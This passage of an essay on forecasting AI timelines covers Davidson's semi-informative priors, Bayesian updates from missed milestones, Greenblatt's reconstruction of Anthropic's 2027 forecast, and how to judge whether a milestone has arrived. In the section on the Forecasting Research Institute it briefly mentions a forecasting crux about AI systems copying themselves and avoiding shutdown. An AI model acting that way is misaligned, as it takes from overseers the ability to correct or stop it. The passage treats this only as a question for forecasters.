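- Notable mathematical conjectures get solved at a rate of about one in 170 per year, though he doubted that solving one is much like building AGI.

He thought all these arguments weak, and settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

With f = 1/300 and calendar years as trials, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 comes to about 4%. Davidson also counted trials in other units, gave 10% to AGI being impossible, and reached a central estimate of 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. His central estimate for 2100 was 20%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2022), an explanation of the method, puts the date of a 10% chance at about 2044 and the median after 2100. (It also gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4%, a slip for 1/300.)

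These figures date from 2021 and were not meant as a complete forecast even then. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard each year how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived, but nothing about what AI systems could do. Ignoring capabilities made the near-term figures too high in 2021, as Davidson said, because the best systems were plainly not close to AGI. The figures also leave out all progress in capabilities since then.

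He also calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% for someone who knew that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2025. Nearly all of this drop comes from the shorter time left, rather than from treating five more years of failure as evidence. In the calendar-year version, the chance by 2036 falls from 4.2% to 2.9%, and it would have fallen to 3.0% if the forecaster had not revised the annual chance.

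Davidson concluded that the failure to develop AGI so far is a poor reason for thinking it very unlikely soon. Anyone whose forecast for 2036 is far below 5% needs other grounds, such as a belief that AGI was always going to take many centuries. The failure does count against being very optimistic both at the start and now. The effect is clearest when "AGI is impossible" is one of the rival hypotheses. This table starts with a 20% probability on that hypothesis in 1956, with v = 1 and calendar years as trials.

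| First-trial probability if AGI is possible | Credence in "impossible" in 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 21% | 1.2% |
| 1/300 | 23% | 3.2% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 6.3% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 7.9% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 5.9% |

Someone who started at 1/10 now gives AGI a lower chance than someone who started at 1/50, because AGI's failure to arrive has shifted so much of the first person's belief to "impossible". Replying to comments on the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson described an extreme case in which Laplace's rule replaces his own. The credence in "impossible" then rises above 90%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls below 2%.

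### Objections to the trials and the start date

In the same discussion, Davidson conceded a possible flaw in his range for f. He chose it in 2021, when he already knew that AGI had not arrived. If that knowledge led him to choose lower values, he counted AGI's non-arrival twice, once in choosing f and again in updating it, and the forecast came out too low. The optimism of AI researchers around 1956 is some reason for a higher f, though he didn't think it could justify anything near 50%.

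The start date is also open to dispute. One could begin in 1945, with the first digital computer, or around 2000, when enough computing power to match a human brain first became affordable. A later start raises the chance by 2036 because it excludes the earlier failures. With f = 1/300 the effect is small, from 4.1% with a 1945 start to 4.8% with a 2000 start. With f = 1/50 each failure lowers the estimate more, so moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance from 12% to 19%.

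The count of failed years could also start in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have wanted to automate their work since then. If every year counts equally, seven thousand years of failure lower the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%, whatever f is. A year in ancient Egypt was much less of an attempt at AGI than 1990 was, so Davidson weighted the early years by population or by technological and economic growth, which made them equivalent to between 139 and 220 modern years. With f = 1/300, the chance by 2036 was then about 3%.

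A more basic complaint is that research doesn't consist of trials with a constant chance of success. In the LessWrong comments on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, one critic called this assumption "obvious nonsense" and the whole model useless. The critic argued that early attempts at any invention have practically no chance, and later ones little more, until the prerequisites are in place and success becomes nearly inevitable. Another commenter offered a counterexample in Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of plant materials as light bulb filaments. The commenter argued that each had a small chance of working, no higher for the thousandth than for the first.

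The critic replied that thousands of inventors in ancient Greece could have worked for centuries without making an electric light, and that inventors had made dozens of incandescent bulbs before Edison's. I think this describes the whole history better than the lottery comparison does, though the lottery describes Edison's part of it.

 The two commenters were describing different spans of time.

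Davidson argues that the assumption makes little difference. He tried models in which AGI needs several achievements, either independent of one another or in a fixed order. In these models, the annual chance of AGI starts near zero, climbs for decades and then slowly declines. He held the chance of AGI within the first century at 25% and found that after about fifty years the annual chance was within a factor of two of the simple model's. With a hundred independent requirements, the estimate for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 6.9%.

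The agreement depends on not knowing how many steps remain. For all Davidson's isolated observer knows, only one remains. Anyone who can see which steps researchers have completed should use that knowledge, and their forecast could then be much higher or lower. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, draws the same distinction in an economic model where transformative AI needs an unknown number of breakthroughs. The households in his model learn "passively", by ruling out years that have passed. He leaves "active" learning, which would come from counting breakthroughs, for later work.

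### Years, researchers or computing power

If effort produces AGI, a year in which effort doubles should count for more than a year in which it stays the same. Davidson therefore tried two other units. One is a 1% increase in the total years of work AI researchers have done. The other is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system.

The units can be compared if one trial is the progress a typical research field makes in a year. Davidson assumed that research effort in such a field grows by 4.3% a year and that research effort in AI had grown by about 11% a year, so each year of AI research counts as roughly two and a half trials. For compute, he assumed that five doublings of the largest training run do as much as one doubling of total research. He started the count at the amount of compute one dollar bought in 1956. By 2020, OpenAI had spent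 about $4.6 million on training the language model GPT-3, and each operation cost a hundred billion times less than in 1956. Compute had therefore doubled about 59 times, which counts as some 190 trials.

| Unit of a trial | Failed trials by the end of 2020 | Chance per trial, starting from 1/300 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 64 | 1/364 | 4% |
| Researcher-years | about 160 | about 1/460 | 8% |
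| Largest training run | about 190 | about 1/490 | 7% to 13% |

The same absence of AGI lowers the chance per trial by 18% in the top row and by nearly 40% in the bottom row. The forecasts are still higher in the lower rows, because rapid growth also means more trials in the years ahead. Someone who thinks that compute drives progress should learn more from each missed year than someone who treats each year as one trial, but should also have given AGI a higher chance of arriving that year.

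The range in the bottom row comes from two guesses about spending. Davidson guessed that the largest training run by 2036 would cost $100 million on the cautious path and $100 billion on the aggressive one, and he gave slightly more weight to the cautious path. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, so spending passed the cautious guess thirteen years early. On the compute view, the years since 2020 have therefore contained many more failed trials than the cautious path implied.

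### Why the early 2030s might matter more

Counting in compute leads to an argument that non-arrival by the early 2030s would be unusually informative. It runs as follows:

1. The compute behind the largest AI systems has grown far faster than the economy, and this growth must slow by about the early 2030s.
2. The chance of reaching the milestone in a given year depends mainly on how much compute grows in that year.
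3. Nothing else will speed up enough to make good the loss.
4. So the hazard rate is higher before the slowdown than after it, and a wait through the fast years rules out more than an equally long wait later.

Arithmetic supports the claim that growth in training spending must slow. Davidson reports that spending on the largest training runs rose more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. If it had kept rising tenfold every two years from GPT-3's $4.6 million, a single run would cost $460 billion in 2030 and $46 trillion in 2034, a large fraction of the world's annual output. Plans made in 2025 already left room for few further tenfold increases. That January, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a project to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years, and in March Anthropic asked for 50 additional gigawatts of power by 2027.

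It is much less certain when the slowdown will come than that it will come. Those plans also show that investors will pay sums that seemed unrealistic in 2021, and what happened to Davidson's $100 million figure is a reason not to be sure where spending will stop. If AI earns enough, it can pay for further growth. Compute would also keep growing after spending levelled off, because chips get cheaper. Davidson projected that prices would fall a hundredfold between 2020 and 2036.

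Some people who build AI systems think progress depends on compute. Amodei, for instance, based his June 2026 forecast on the scaling laws. But Davidson treated the link as an interesting hypothesis, and his own evidence shows that progress also comes from better algorithms. OpenAI found that these had cut the compute needed for a given performance on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, by a factor of 44 in seven years. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which gained much of its skill at reasoning from further training of an existing model, without a larger initial run. These examples count against measuring progress by the largest run alone, but they count less against compute in general, because researchers need compute to find and test better methods.

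The weakest premise is that nothing else will make up for slower growth in compute. If AI systems take over much of AI research, research effort could jump just as compute growth slows. If OpenAI met its goal of automating AI research by March 2028, the jump would come before the slowdown. But if the predicted milestone is itself the full automation of AI research, only partial automation can help reach it, and a missed 2028 goal would make the premise stronger than it is now.

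If all the premises hold, one of Davidson's models shows how large the effect could be. It spreads 80% of the probability evenly across the 20 tenfold increases in compute between 10^21 operations (roughly what a human brain performs in two weeks) and 10^41 (an estimate for the whole of animal evolution), so each increase carries 4%. If spending rises tenfold every two years and compute prices fall as he projected, growth in compute covers 2.5 percentage points of that probability a year, but only 0.5 once spending stops rising. If spending stops rising in 2032, the median arrival date is some thirty years later, and each year before 2032 without the milestone pushes it back by about two and a half years.

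The original distribution already implied most of that. The shift between rival hypotheses is separate, and in this model it is modest. The model gives about a 34% chance of arrival from 2020 to 2032, so non-arrival can lower its odds against a rival by at most a factor of 1.5. The early 2030s are a severe test only of the view that present methods and a few more years of growth will be enough. If that view gives an 80% chance of arrival by 2032, non-arrival can lower its odds by up to a factor of five. The drop would be smaller if a war or a pause cut off the compute first, because the trials the view relied on would not have taken place.

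### If arrival would have killed the observers

If advanced AI would kill everyone, as some people expect, nobody would ever see that the milestone had arrived, so seeing that it hasn't may seem uninformative. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom raised a related worry about observation selection in 2010. They argued that we can't infer the frequency of the worst catastrophes directly from the past, because we wouldn't exist if one had happened. They called this the anthropic shadow.

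A forecast made in advance is different because the forecaster, alive in 2025, had no guarantee of being alive in 2028. Their survival is therefore part of the evidence. In an example from the philosopher John Leslie, a prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen and survives. He couldn't have observed his own death, but he can still reasonably suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. By the same reasoning, the probability of model A should fall from 50% to 36% whether or not arrival would have been fatal.

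Someone who rejects this and compares only the worlds with survivors will still usually get nearly the same answer. If arrival had a 10% chance of killing everyone by the end of 2027, model A's probability falls to 37% instead of 36%. If the chance was 50%, model A's probability falls to 41%. The update disappears only if arrival was certain to kill everyone before the date of the check.

A commenter on Davidson's forum post argued in the opposite direction. The number of people interested in AI timing grows as AGI approaches, so a randomly chosen one should expect to live near the end of the wait. If their number grows exponentially, half of them live within the last doubling. But this treats each of us as a random draw from people interested in AI timing, without justifying that choice of group. A draw from everyone alive since 1956 would put the end much further off.

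## What missed intermediate milestones show

Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI in early 2027 also implies a good deal about 2026, and people can check that part first. Anyone who waits until July 2027 to judge the forecast will get the answer too late to use it. Governments and companies will have lost months of preparation if powerful AI arrives on time, and those who believed the forecast will have spent those months planning for something that didn't happen if it doesn't.

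Missing an earlier step can count more against a forecaster than missing the final date. If a forecaster gave the main milestone a 50% chance of arriving by its date, a miss lowers the odds that their model is right by at most a factor of 2. The same forecaster might give 90% to an easier step a year earlier, because it would happen even in many of the cases where the main milestone comes late. Missing that step could lower the odds by a factor of 10.

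### Steps that separate two views

An intermediate milestone is informative if it is much more likely under one view than under another. Model A, again, gives a 50% chance of arrival by the end of 2027, and model B gives 10%. In this example, we start with even odds between them, and A gives an 80% chance that by June 2026 AI will make research engineers at a leading company three times as fast, while B gives 10%. If the engineers are not three times as fast by then, the likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.9, or 0.22, and the credence in A falls from 50% to 18%. Without the milestone, non-arrival by the end of 2027 would have lowered it only to 36%, and eighteen months later. If the engineers do become three times as fast by June 2026, the ratio is 8 and the credence in A rises to 89%.

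Suppose instead that the step is a large jump in the record score on a popular coding test, which has a probability of 60% under A and 55% under B. A miss lowers the credence in A to 47%, and a hit raises it to 52%. The result is weak evidence about which model is right, even though a new record may get far more press than the speed of the engineers.

Some steps are much more informative in one direction than the other. Suppose the chance that companies keep enlarging their training runs through 2026 is 98% under A and 60% under B. A halt would then cut the credence in A from 50% to 5%, while continued growth would raise it only to 62%. If a breakthrough has a 20% chance under A and 1% under B, its arrival would raise the credence in A from 50% to 95%, while its absence would lower it only to 45%. People who doubt a forecast should therefore look for steps it requires, and those who believe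 it should look for steps that its rivals nearly rule out.

### Greenblatt's reconstruction

Anthropic had published no intermediate milestones apart from Amodei's prediction that AI would soon write 90% of code, so Ryan Greenblatt proposed some in a November 2025 post for Redwood Research. They are his guess at what a 50% chance of powerful AI by early 2027 would imply, not Anthropic's own predictions.

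In *AI 2027*, AI reaches roughly this level in September 2027. Greenblatt judged that by October 2025 the real world had got about as far as the scenario had in June 2025, 27 months before it reaches that level. To get there by March 2027, the real world would have to cover those 27 months of progress in 17, hence his figure of 60%. He then filled in the steps using his own judgement, assuming that progress would speed up.

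| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3x | (starting point) |
| March 2026 | 1.8x | Usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day; people write very little code by hand |
| June 2026 | almost 3x | Usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | about 5x | Usually completes tasks of many months; with some management, does a junior research engineer's job |
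| December 2026 | – | Automates research engineering fully or almost fully |
| February 2027 | – | Automates AI research and development fully or almost fully |
| March 2027 | – | Powerful AI finishes training |

A 2x speed-up means that AI helps the company as much as having all its research engineers do their engineering work twice as fast, including design and meetings. Overall AI progress speeds up much less. Greenblatt thought that even engineers working ten times as fast might speed up overall progress by only about 70%.

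He also assumed that Anthropic expected fairly smooth progress. If the company had expected a sudden breakthrough late in 2026, ordinary progress that spring and summer would be only weak evidence against its forecast.

Greenblatt's own 6% rested mainly on a trend measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for them. The trend pointed to about 16 hours by the end of 2026, when the reconstruction already had research engineering automated. Greenblatt expected December 2026 to look roughly like the table's entry for March 2026, with engineers working about 1.75 times as fast. He thought powerful AI by early 2027 would probably require a kind of breakthrough that happens roughly once a decade. Even if AI fully automated engineering by the end of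 2026, he thought powerful AI would probably not follow within months, because the last few skills might be hard to train.

He gave some weight to one opposing argument, that the trend might be a poor guide because eighteen months earlier AI systems could hardly do software engineering on their own and companies had not yet tried hard to make them good at long tasks. He put the chance that AI would speed up engineering more than tenfold by the end of 2026 at 15%.

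He would count the forecast as clearly falsified if, at the start of July 2027, AI systems obviously could not do any of the following:

- carry out AI research and development with almost no human help;
- do nearly all the remote scientific research of a given company, in most fields;
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

This is generous to Anthropic. Greenblatt took "early 2027" to mean the first four months of the year and allowed two extra months, and success at just one item would make the result debatable. He thought the first item would be the easiest to settle, at least for people who work at AI companies.

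He also wrote down in advance how he would react to four versions of 2026. If the year went as he expected, he would move his timelines slightly later and lower his probability of fully automated AI research before 2029. He would also become more confident that present methods would lead to powerful AI within 15 years, and probably within 10. He thought Anthropic should treat such a year as a dramatic failure of its forecast and say so. If events kept up with the reconstruction through June, he would put about 20% on full automation of AI research before May 2027 and move his median date for it earlier, to about mid-2029, while Anthropic could become somewhat more confident. If progress was slower than he expected, he thought everyone should lengthen their timelines, Anthropic most of all.

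The remaining possibility was a year in which progress was faster than he expected but slower than in the reconstruction. He would then shorten his timelines, and Anthropic should probably lengthen its own. The same facts would move them in opposite directions because they started from different expectations, and their timelines would end up closer together.

### How the steps compare with 2026

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from spring 2026, Greenblatt guessed with low confidence that AI was speeding up research engineering by about 1.75x. By that estimate, the reconstruction's March step of 1.8x came almost on time. His own forecast did not reach 1.75x until the end of the year, so on this measure it was about eight months too slow.

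The June step is harder to judge. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, gave a productivity gain of 4x, which would have met that step early if taken at face value. Greenblatt doubted the figure and thought that well-informed employees would put the gain closer to 1.5x. The 4x might mean only that people would need four times as long to do their current tasks without AI, and they may do many of those tasks only because AI has made them quick. METR (2026) had similar doubts about a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report, because of its small sample, its framing and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. Output figures are also inconclusive. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this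 almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

The Automated Coder is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. If Greenblatt came to believe that AI was as valuable as having the whole technical staff work four times as fast, his median forecast for this milestone would move from four years away to about 1.3. Most of that change would come from learning that the models were already further along than he had thought, and only a little from expecting faster progress afterwards.

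By the autumn, staff using Anthropic's best internal model were telling METR that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported with an earlier model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reached a similar number by a different method. She started from the estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. She reasoned that researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two, because better algorithms are only one source of improvement and labour is only one input to them. She estimated a speedup of four to nine times, and perhaps ten after allowing for new ideas becoming harder to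 find. If she is right, Anthropic had passed the September step of 5x by October.

Her inference is sensitive to its assumptions. In Greenblatt's version of the calculation, two-thirds of AI progress comes from algorithms and one-third from larger training runs. If AI makes the staff L times as fast, then

speed of AI progress = (2/3) × L^0.55 + 1/3

If the left side is 2, L is 5.3, almost exactly the September step. But Greenblatt was unsure of the exponent and thought 0.3 and 0.7 were somewhat plausible too. An exponent of 0.3 gives an L of about 21, while 0.7 gives 3.7, which would fall short of the step. The doubling is also uncertain. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR thought the true figure could be as low as 1.3. In that case, the staff would only need to have become about twice as fast.

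As for the December step, people were still running the research in October, and the acceleration came mostly from their use of AI as an assistant. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded to METR in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say by how much, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. He also repeated METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Cotra notes that Anthropic went further in the filing for its stock market listing, where it said that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling of the pace of progress because of AI.

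By April, Greenblatt had already raised his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. By his definition powerful AI can do that research, so his chance of powerful AI by the same date can't have been above 30% either. He had read Anthropic's statement that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration" as a probability of perhaps 80%. Before METR's assessment, then, he had moved a long way towards Anthropic's view but was still far from sharing it.

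The reconstruction has done better than its author expected, at least through its early steps. The steps separate the two views well, but they are hard to check in practice because the evidence is inside the companies, and even people there have to estimate it. Greenblatt still considers the size of the staff speed-up an unusually promising question to settle, because the answer could change people's timelines. He would shorten his a good deal if the speed-up proved much higher than he thinks, and he guesses that some people at Anthropic would lengthen theirs if it proved much lower.

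### When a missed step should not lengthen a timeline

Greenblatt had thought it plausible that by the summer of 2025 AI systems would complete half of the eight-hour tasks in a collection like METR's. They didn't, and that August he concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) that full automation of AI research before 2028 would now probably require a large, trend-breaking breakthrough. Within eight months he had shifted back toward earlier dates, because several new models in a row had beaten his expectations and he had watched AI systems finish software projects that would take people months or years.

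He was right to count the miss as evidence against very fast progress, but later evidence outweighed it. In the example of models A and B, missing the June step multiplies the odds on A by 0.22. If other news that summer is nine times as likely under A as under B, the miss and the news together multiply the odds by about 2, and the credence in A ends the summer at 67%, higher than it began.

The right response to the August 2025 miss also depended on what a forecaster had expected. The length of task that AI could manage was doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer record. Someone who had expected a sudden leap should have predicted slower progress than before, but someone who had extended the longer record should have predicted faster progress, even though a step that others predicted had not arrived.

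Steps can also come out of order, or not at all. In the reconstruction, AI builds huge software projects from scratch in October or November 2026, such as a rewrite in another language of the compiler that turns Rust code into runnable programs. By April, Greenblatt was reporting work of this kind. Claude had written a C compiler almost entirely on its own, and in two of his own trials AI systems had done what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. Such projects suit AI because it can write tests for the software and correct its mistakes until the tests pass. He had expected AI to handle tasks about 4 times as long when the results were this easy to check and the work needed few new ideas, but the factor seemed to be about 20. On ordinary tasks inside AI companies, which call for more judgement, AI could manage tasks only a half or a third as long as in METR's collection.

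A forecaster who assumes only one route to the milestone will overstate how much a missed step counts against a model. Suppose model A allows a 30% chance of reaching the milestone by some other route, on which the June step has only a 10% chance of happening. The chance of the step under A is then 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 10%, or 59% instead of 80%. A miss now lowers the credence in A to 31% instead of 18%. A model with many routes also gains less when the step does arrive.

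### Several misses with one cause

Suppose a forecast implies five milestones and none arrives on time. Each miss had a 40% chance under model A and an 80% chance under model B, so each halves the odds of A relative to B. If the misses are independent under each model, five of them divide the odds by 32, which lowers a 50% credence in A to about 3%.

Steps in a timeline are rarely independent. Most of the steps in Greenblatt's table measure the same thing at different dates, and he derived all of them from one scenario and one judgement about how far the world was behind that scenario in October 2025. If he misjudged the starting point by six months, every later step would slip for the same reason.

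A simple model shows how much this matters. With probability r, the five steps share a single cause and all succeed or fail together. Otherwise they are independent. In this model r is also the correlation between any two steps. If m is the chance of each miss, the chance of five misses is

r × m + (1 − r) × m^5

and the results are as follows.

| Correlation between steps | Five misses under A | Five misses under B | Credence in A, starting from 50% | Worth this many independent misses |
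|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 33% | 3% | 5 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 37% | 12% | 2.9 |
| 0.2 | 9% | 42% | 17% | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 21% | 56% | 27% | 1.5 |
| 1 | 40% | 80% | 33% | 1 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between the misses reduces the evidence they provide by about two-fifths. At a correlation of 0.5, four more misses after the first together add only half as much evidence as the first did.

Correlation weakens the evidence from hits even more than the evidence from misses. Each hit is three times as likely under A as under B, so five independent hits would multiply the odds on A by 243. With a correlation of 0.5, they multiply the odds by 3.4, barely more than a single hit does. Five correct predictions in one year may therefore reflect only one correct judgment by the forecaster.

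One can avoid counting the same error repeatedly by asking how likely each step was given what had already happened. With a correlation of 0.5, the probability of a second miss after the first is 70% under A and 90% under B. The second miss then multiplies the odds on A by 0.78 instead of 0.5. Picking steps that would fail for different reasons also helps. Greenblatt's forecast that AI companies would earn about $100 billion a year by May 2027, for instance, depends on customers as well as on what the models can do.

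### Looking for questions that would change minds

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has tried to find informative early steps systematically. Its work concerned the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100, but the method also applies to predicting when milestones arrive.

For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters from May 2022 to October 2023. They asked each person for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and then for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would shift that probability a lot. The result was a conditional tree, a diagram in which each event branches into "happens" and "doesn't happen" and each branch ends with a revised probability. The researchers turned the events into 75 precise questions,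 and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how their probability of extinction would change if it did or didn't happen.

The researchers scored each question by its value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their belief. A question about an event that would shock everyone scores low if nobody thinks the event will happen. The researchers expressed each score as a percentage of the maximum possible. They compared 13 of their questions with the 10 AI questions that had drawn the most forecasters on two public platforms, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all 10. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms.

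But a score nine times higher than a very small one is still small. The best 2030 question, on whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of things like elections, housing or their own bank accounts, scored 3.55%. A popular platform question on when machines would match human intelligence scored 0.14%. Any ranking of the questions is also weakly supported, because it relies on eight people working quickly on unlikely and distant events.

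In April and May 2023, the institute's other project recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Over eight weeks they read, argued online and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and move their beliefs the most. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of those who lowered their estimates credited the attention that policymakers had begun to give AI, rather than anything the sceptics had said.

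One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that the answer should narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant by about 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7, or roughly 5%. Questions about the near-term economy, and many about what AI systems could do, should narrow it even less.

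In an example from the report, even a fairly good crux leaves people far apart. A worried participant starts at 25% and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. They would go down to 6.2% if it happened and up to 29.7% if it didn't. A question of equal value to a sceptic who starts at 1% would move them to 3.37% if the event happened and 0.41% if it didn't. In each case, the most likely outcome is a small step further in the direction the person already leaned. The groups also tended to care about different questions, so settling one group's doubts would often not change the other group's view.

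A dispute over timelines need not close as slowly. The worried group and the sceptics both thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. They disagreed about how dangerous it would be and how soon it would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median date for that was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Greenblatt and Anthropic disagreed about events sixteen months away, and their forecasts for the following summer already differed widely.

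Both projects also depend on people's guesses about how they will react to future news. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, as the questions begin to resolve in 2030, whether the forecasters change their minds as they said they would.

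## Deciding whether a milestone has arrived

Someone has to judge whether a milestone has arrived, and informed people disagreed about several AI forecasts that came due in 2025 and 2026. The calculations so far have left out this judgment by treating arrival as directly observable.

The general difficulty is older than AI. Philosophers of science call it the Duhem–Quine thesis, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. It holds that nobody can test a hypothesis on its own, because a hypothesis yields a prediction only together with other assumptions. For a timeline, these are a definition of the milestone, a way of measuring it, and background beliefs about the world:

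forecast + definition + measurement + background → people observe the milestone by the date

If a milestone was forecast with certainty and nobody observes it, it follows only that the forecast or at least one of the assumptions used to test it is wrong. With a probabilistic forecast, the forecast and the assumptions may all be right, because the less likely outcome sometimes happens.

When a test finds no sign of a predicted milestone, whether people blame the forecast or the test depends on what they believed beforehand. Suppose the test detects the milestone 85% of the time when it has arrived and never gives a false alarm. Someone who had put the chance of arrival at 90% would have given a negative result a probability of 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.15, or 0.235. Cases where the milestone arrived and the test missed it account for 0.135 of that, so this person should now think it 57% likely that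 the test is wrong. Someone who started at 10% should put that at under 2%. Both have applied Bayes' theorem correctly, and arguing more about the forecast won't resolve their disagreement. They need to check the test, for instance on systems whose abilities they already know.

The AI Futures Project attributes part of the poor marks for its *AI 2027* forecast to having overestimated how much AI was already speeding up coding at the time of publication. Its forecasters made this error because METR had not yet released a study in which AI tools slowed developers down. They now think the speed-up in late 2025 was about what they had believed it to be early that year. Coding did speed up over the year, but from a lower starting point than they had assumed, so grading the forecast only on the level reached is arguably too harsh.

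### Whose code, and who counts it

In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted when AI would be writing 90% of the code: "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He didn't say whose code he meant. About seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* went through the possibilities.

| Code that counts | AI's share, by Redwood Research's estimate | Forecast |
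|---|---|---|
| Lines merged by some teams at Anthropic | around 90% | came true |
| Lines merged by all of Anthropic | about 50% | missed |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | probably closer to 90% than 50% | debatable |
| All professional software | no figure, but clearly lower | missed |

Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether this meant all the company's code, Amodei said it held on many teams but not uniformly.

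Redwood Research defined which code counted before judging the forecast. It counted code from work that Anthropic's employees do or might otherwise have done, measured mainly by what they merge into shared code. It excluded code that models produce during their own training. Code that nobody would have bothered to write without AI still counted if a person might plausibly have written it. By this rule the forecast failed, and reaching 90% looked likely to take 9 to 15 months instead of three to six. Redwood Research read Amodei as giving about a 65% chance of success within six months, and estimated that it deserved a little over one bit of credit for its own doubts, where one bit is a factor of two in the odds. A miss on a 65% forecast can shift the odds against the forecaster by at most a factor of 1/0.35, or 2.9.

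In January 2026, ten months after the forecast, Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said in a post on X that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated (Fortune, 2026). That would fit Redwood Research's revised range if he was counting in the same way, but a social media post is weak evidence for such a figure.

Graders outside the company disagree too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists the forecast as missed. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), whose writer had saved the forecast for a year expecting to laugh at it, concludes that Amodei was wrong only in putting the matter too simply. That verdict is lenient partly because it checks a six-month forecast after twelve months.

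OpenAI's "automated research intern" raises the same problem, and in this case the company that set the goal also judged the result. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, Sam Altman set the September 2026 deadline in October 2025. OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had succeeded by its own measurements. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no minimum success rate and no limit on how much help the system may have.

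According to OpenAI, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully over the previous six months. If the agents succeeded at 80% of all such tasks (an invented figure), they completed fewer than 40% without help. OpenAI did not contradict its definition, because "under human direction" allows for help. But anyone who expected an intern that could work on an assignment alone for days and return with the result could reasonably say that the milestone hasn't arrived.

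OpenAI also reported that its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday. eWeek points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the intervention figure, because outsiders would otherwise have had little to argue with.

### One model, several scores

Independent testers remove the conflict of interest, but their results still depend on how they test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a player must work out without instructions. Software called a harness connects the AI model to the games and controls what the model can remember between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

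With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it grows long. The choice of harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best result on the Standard harness.

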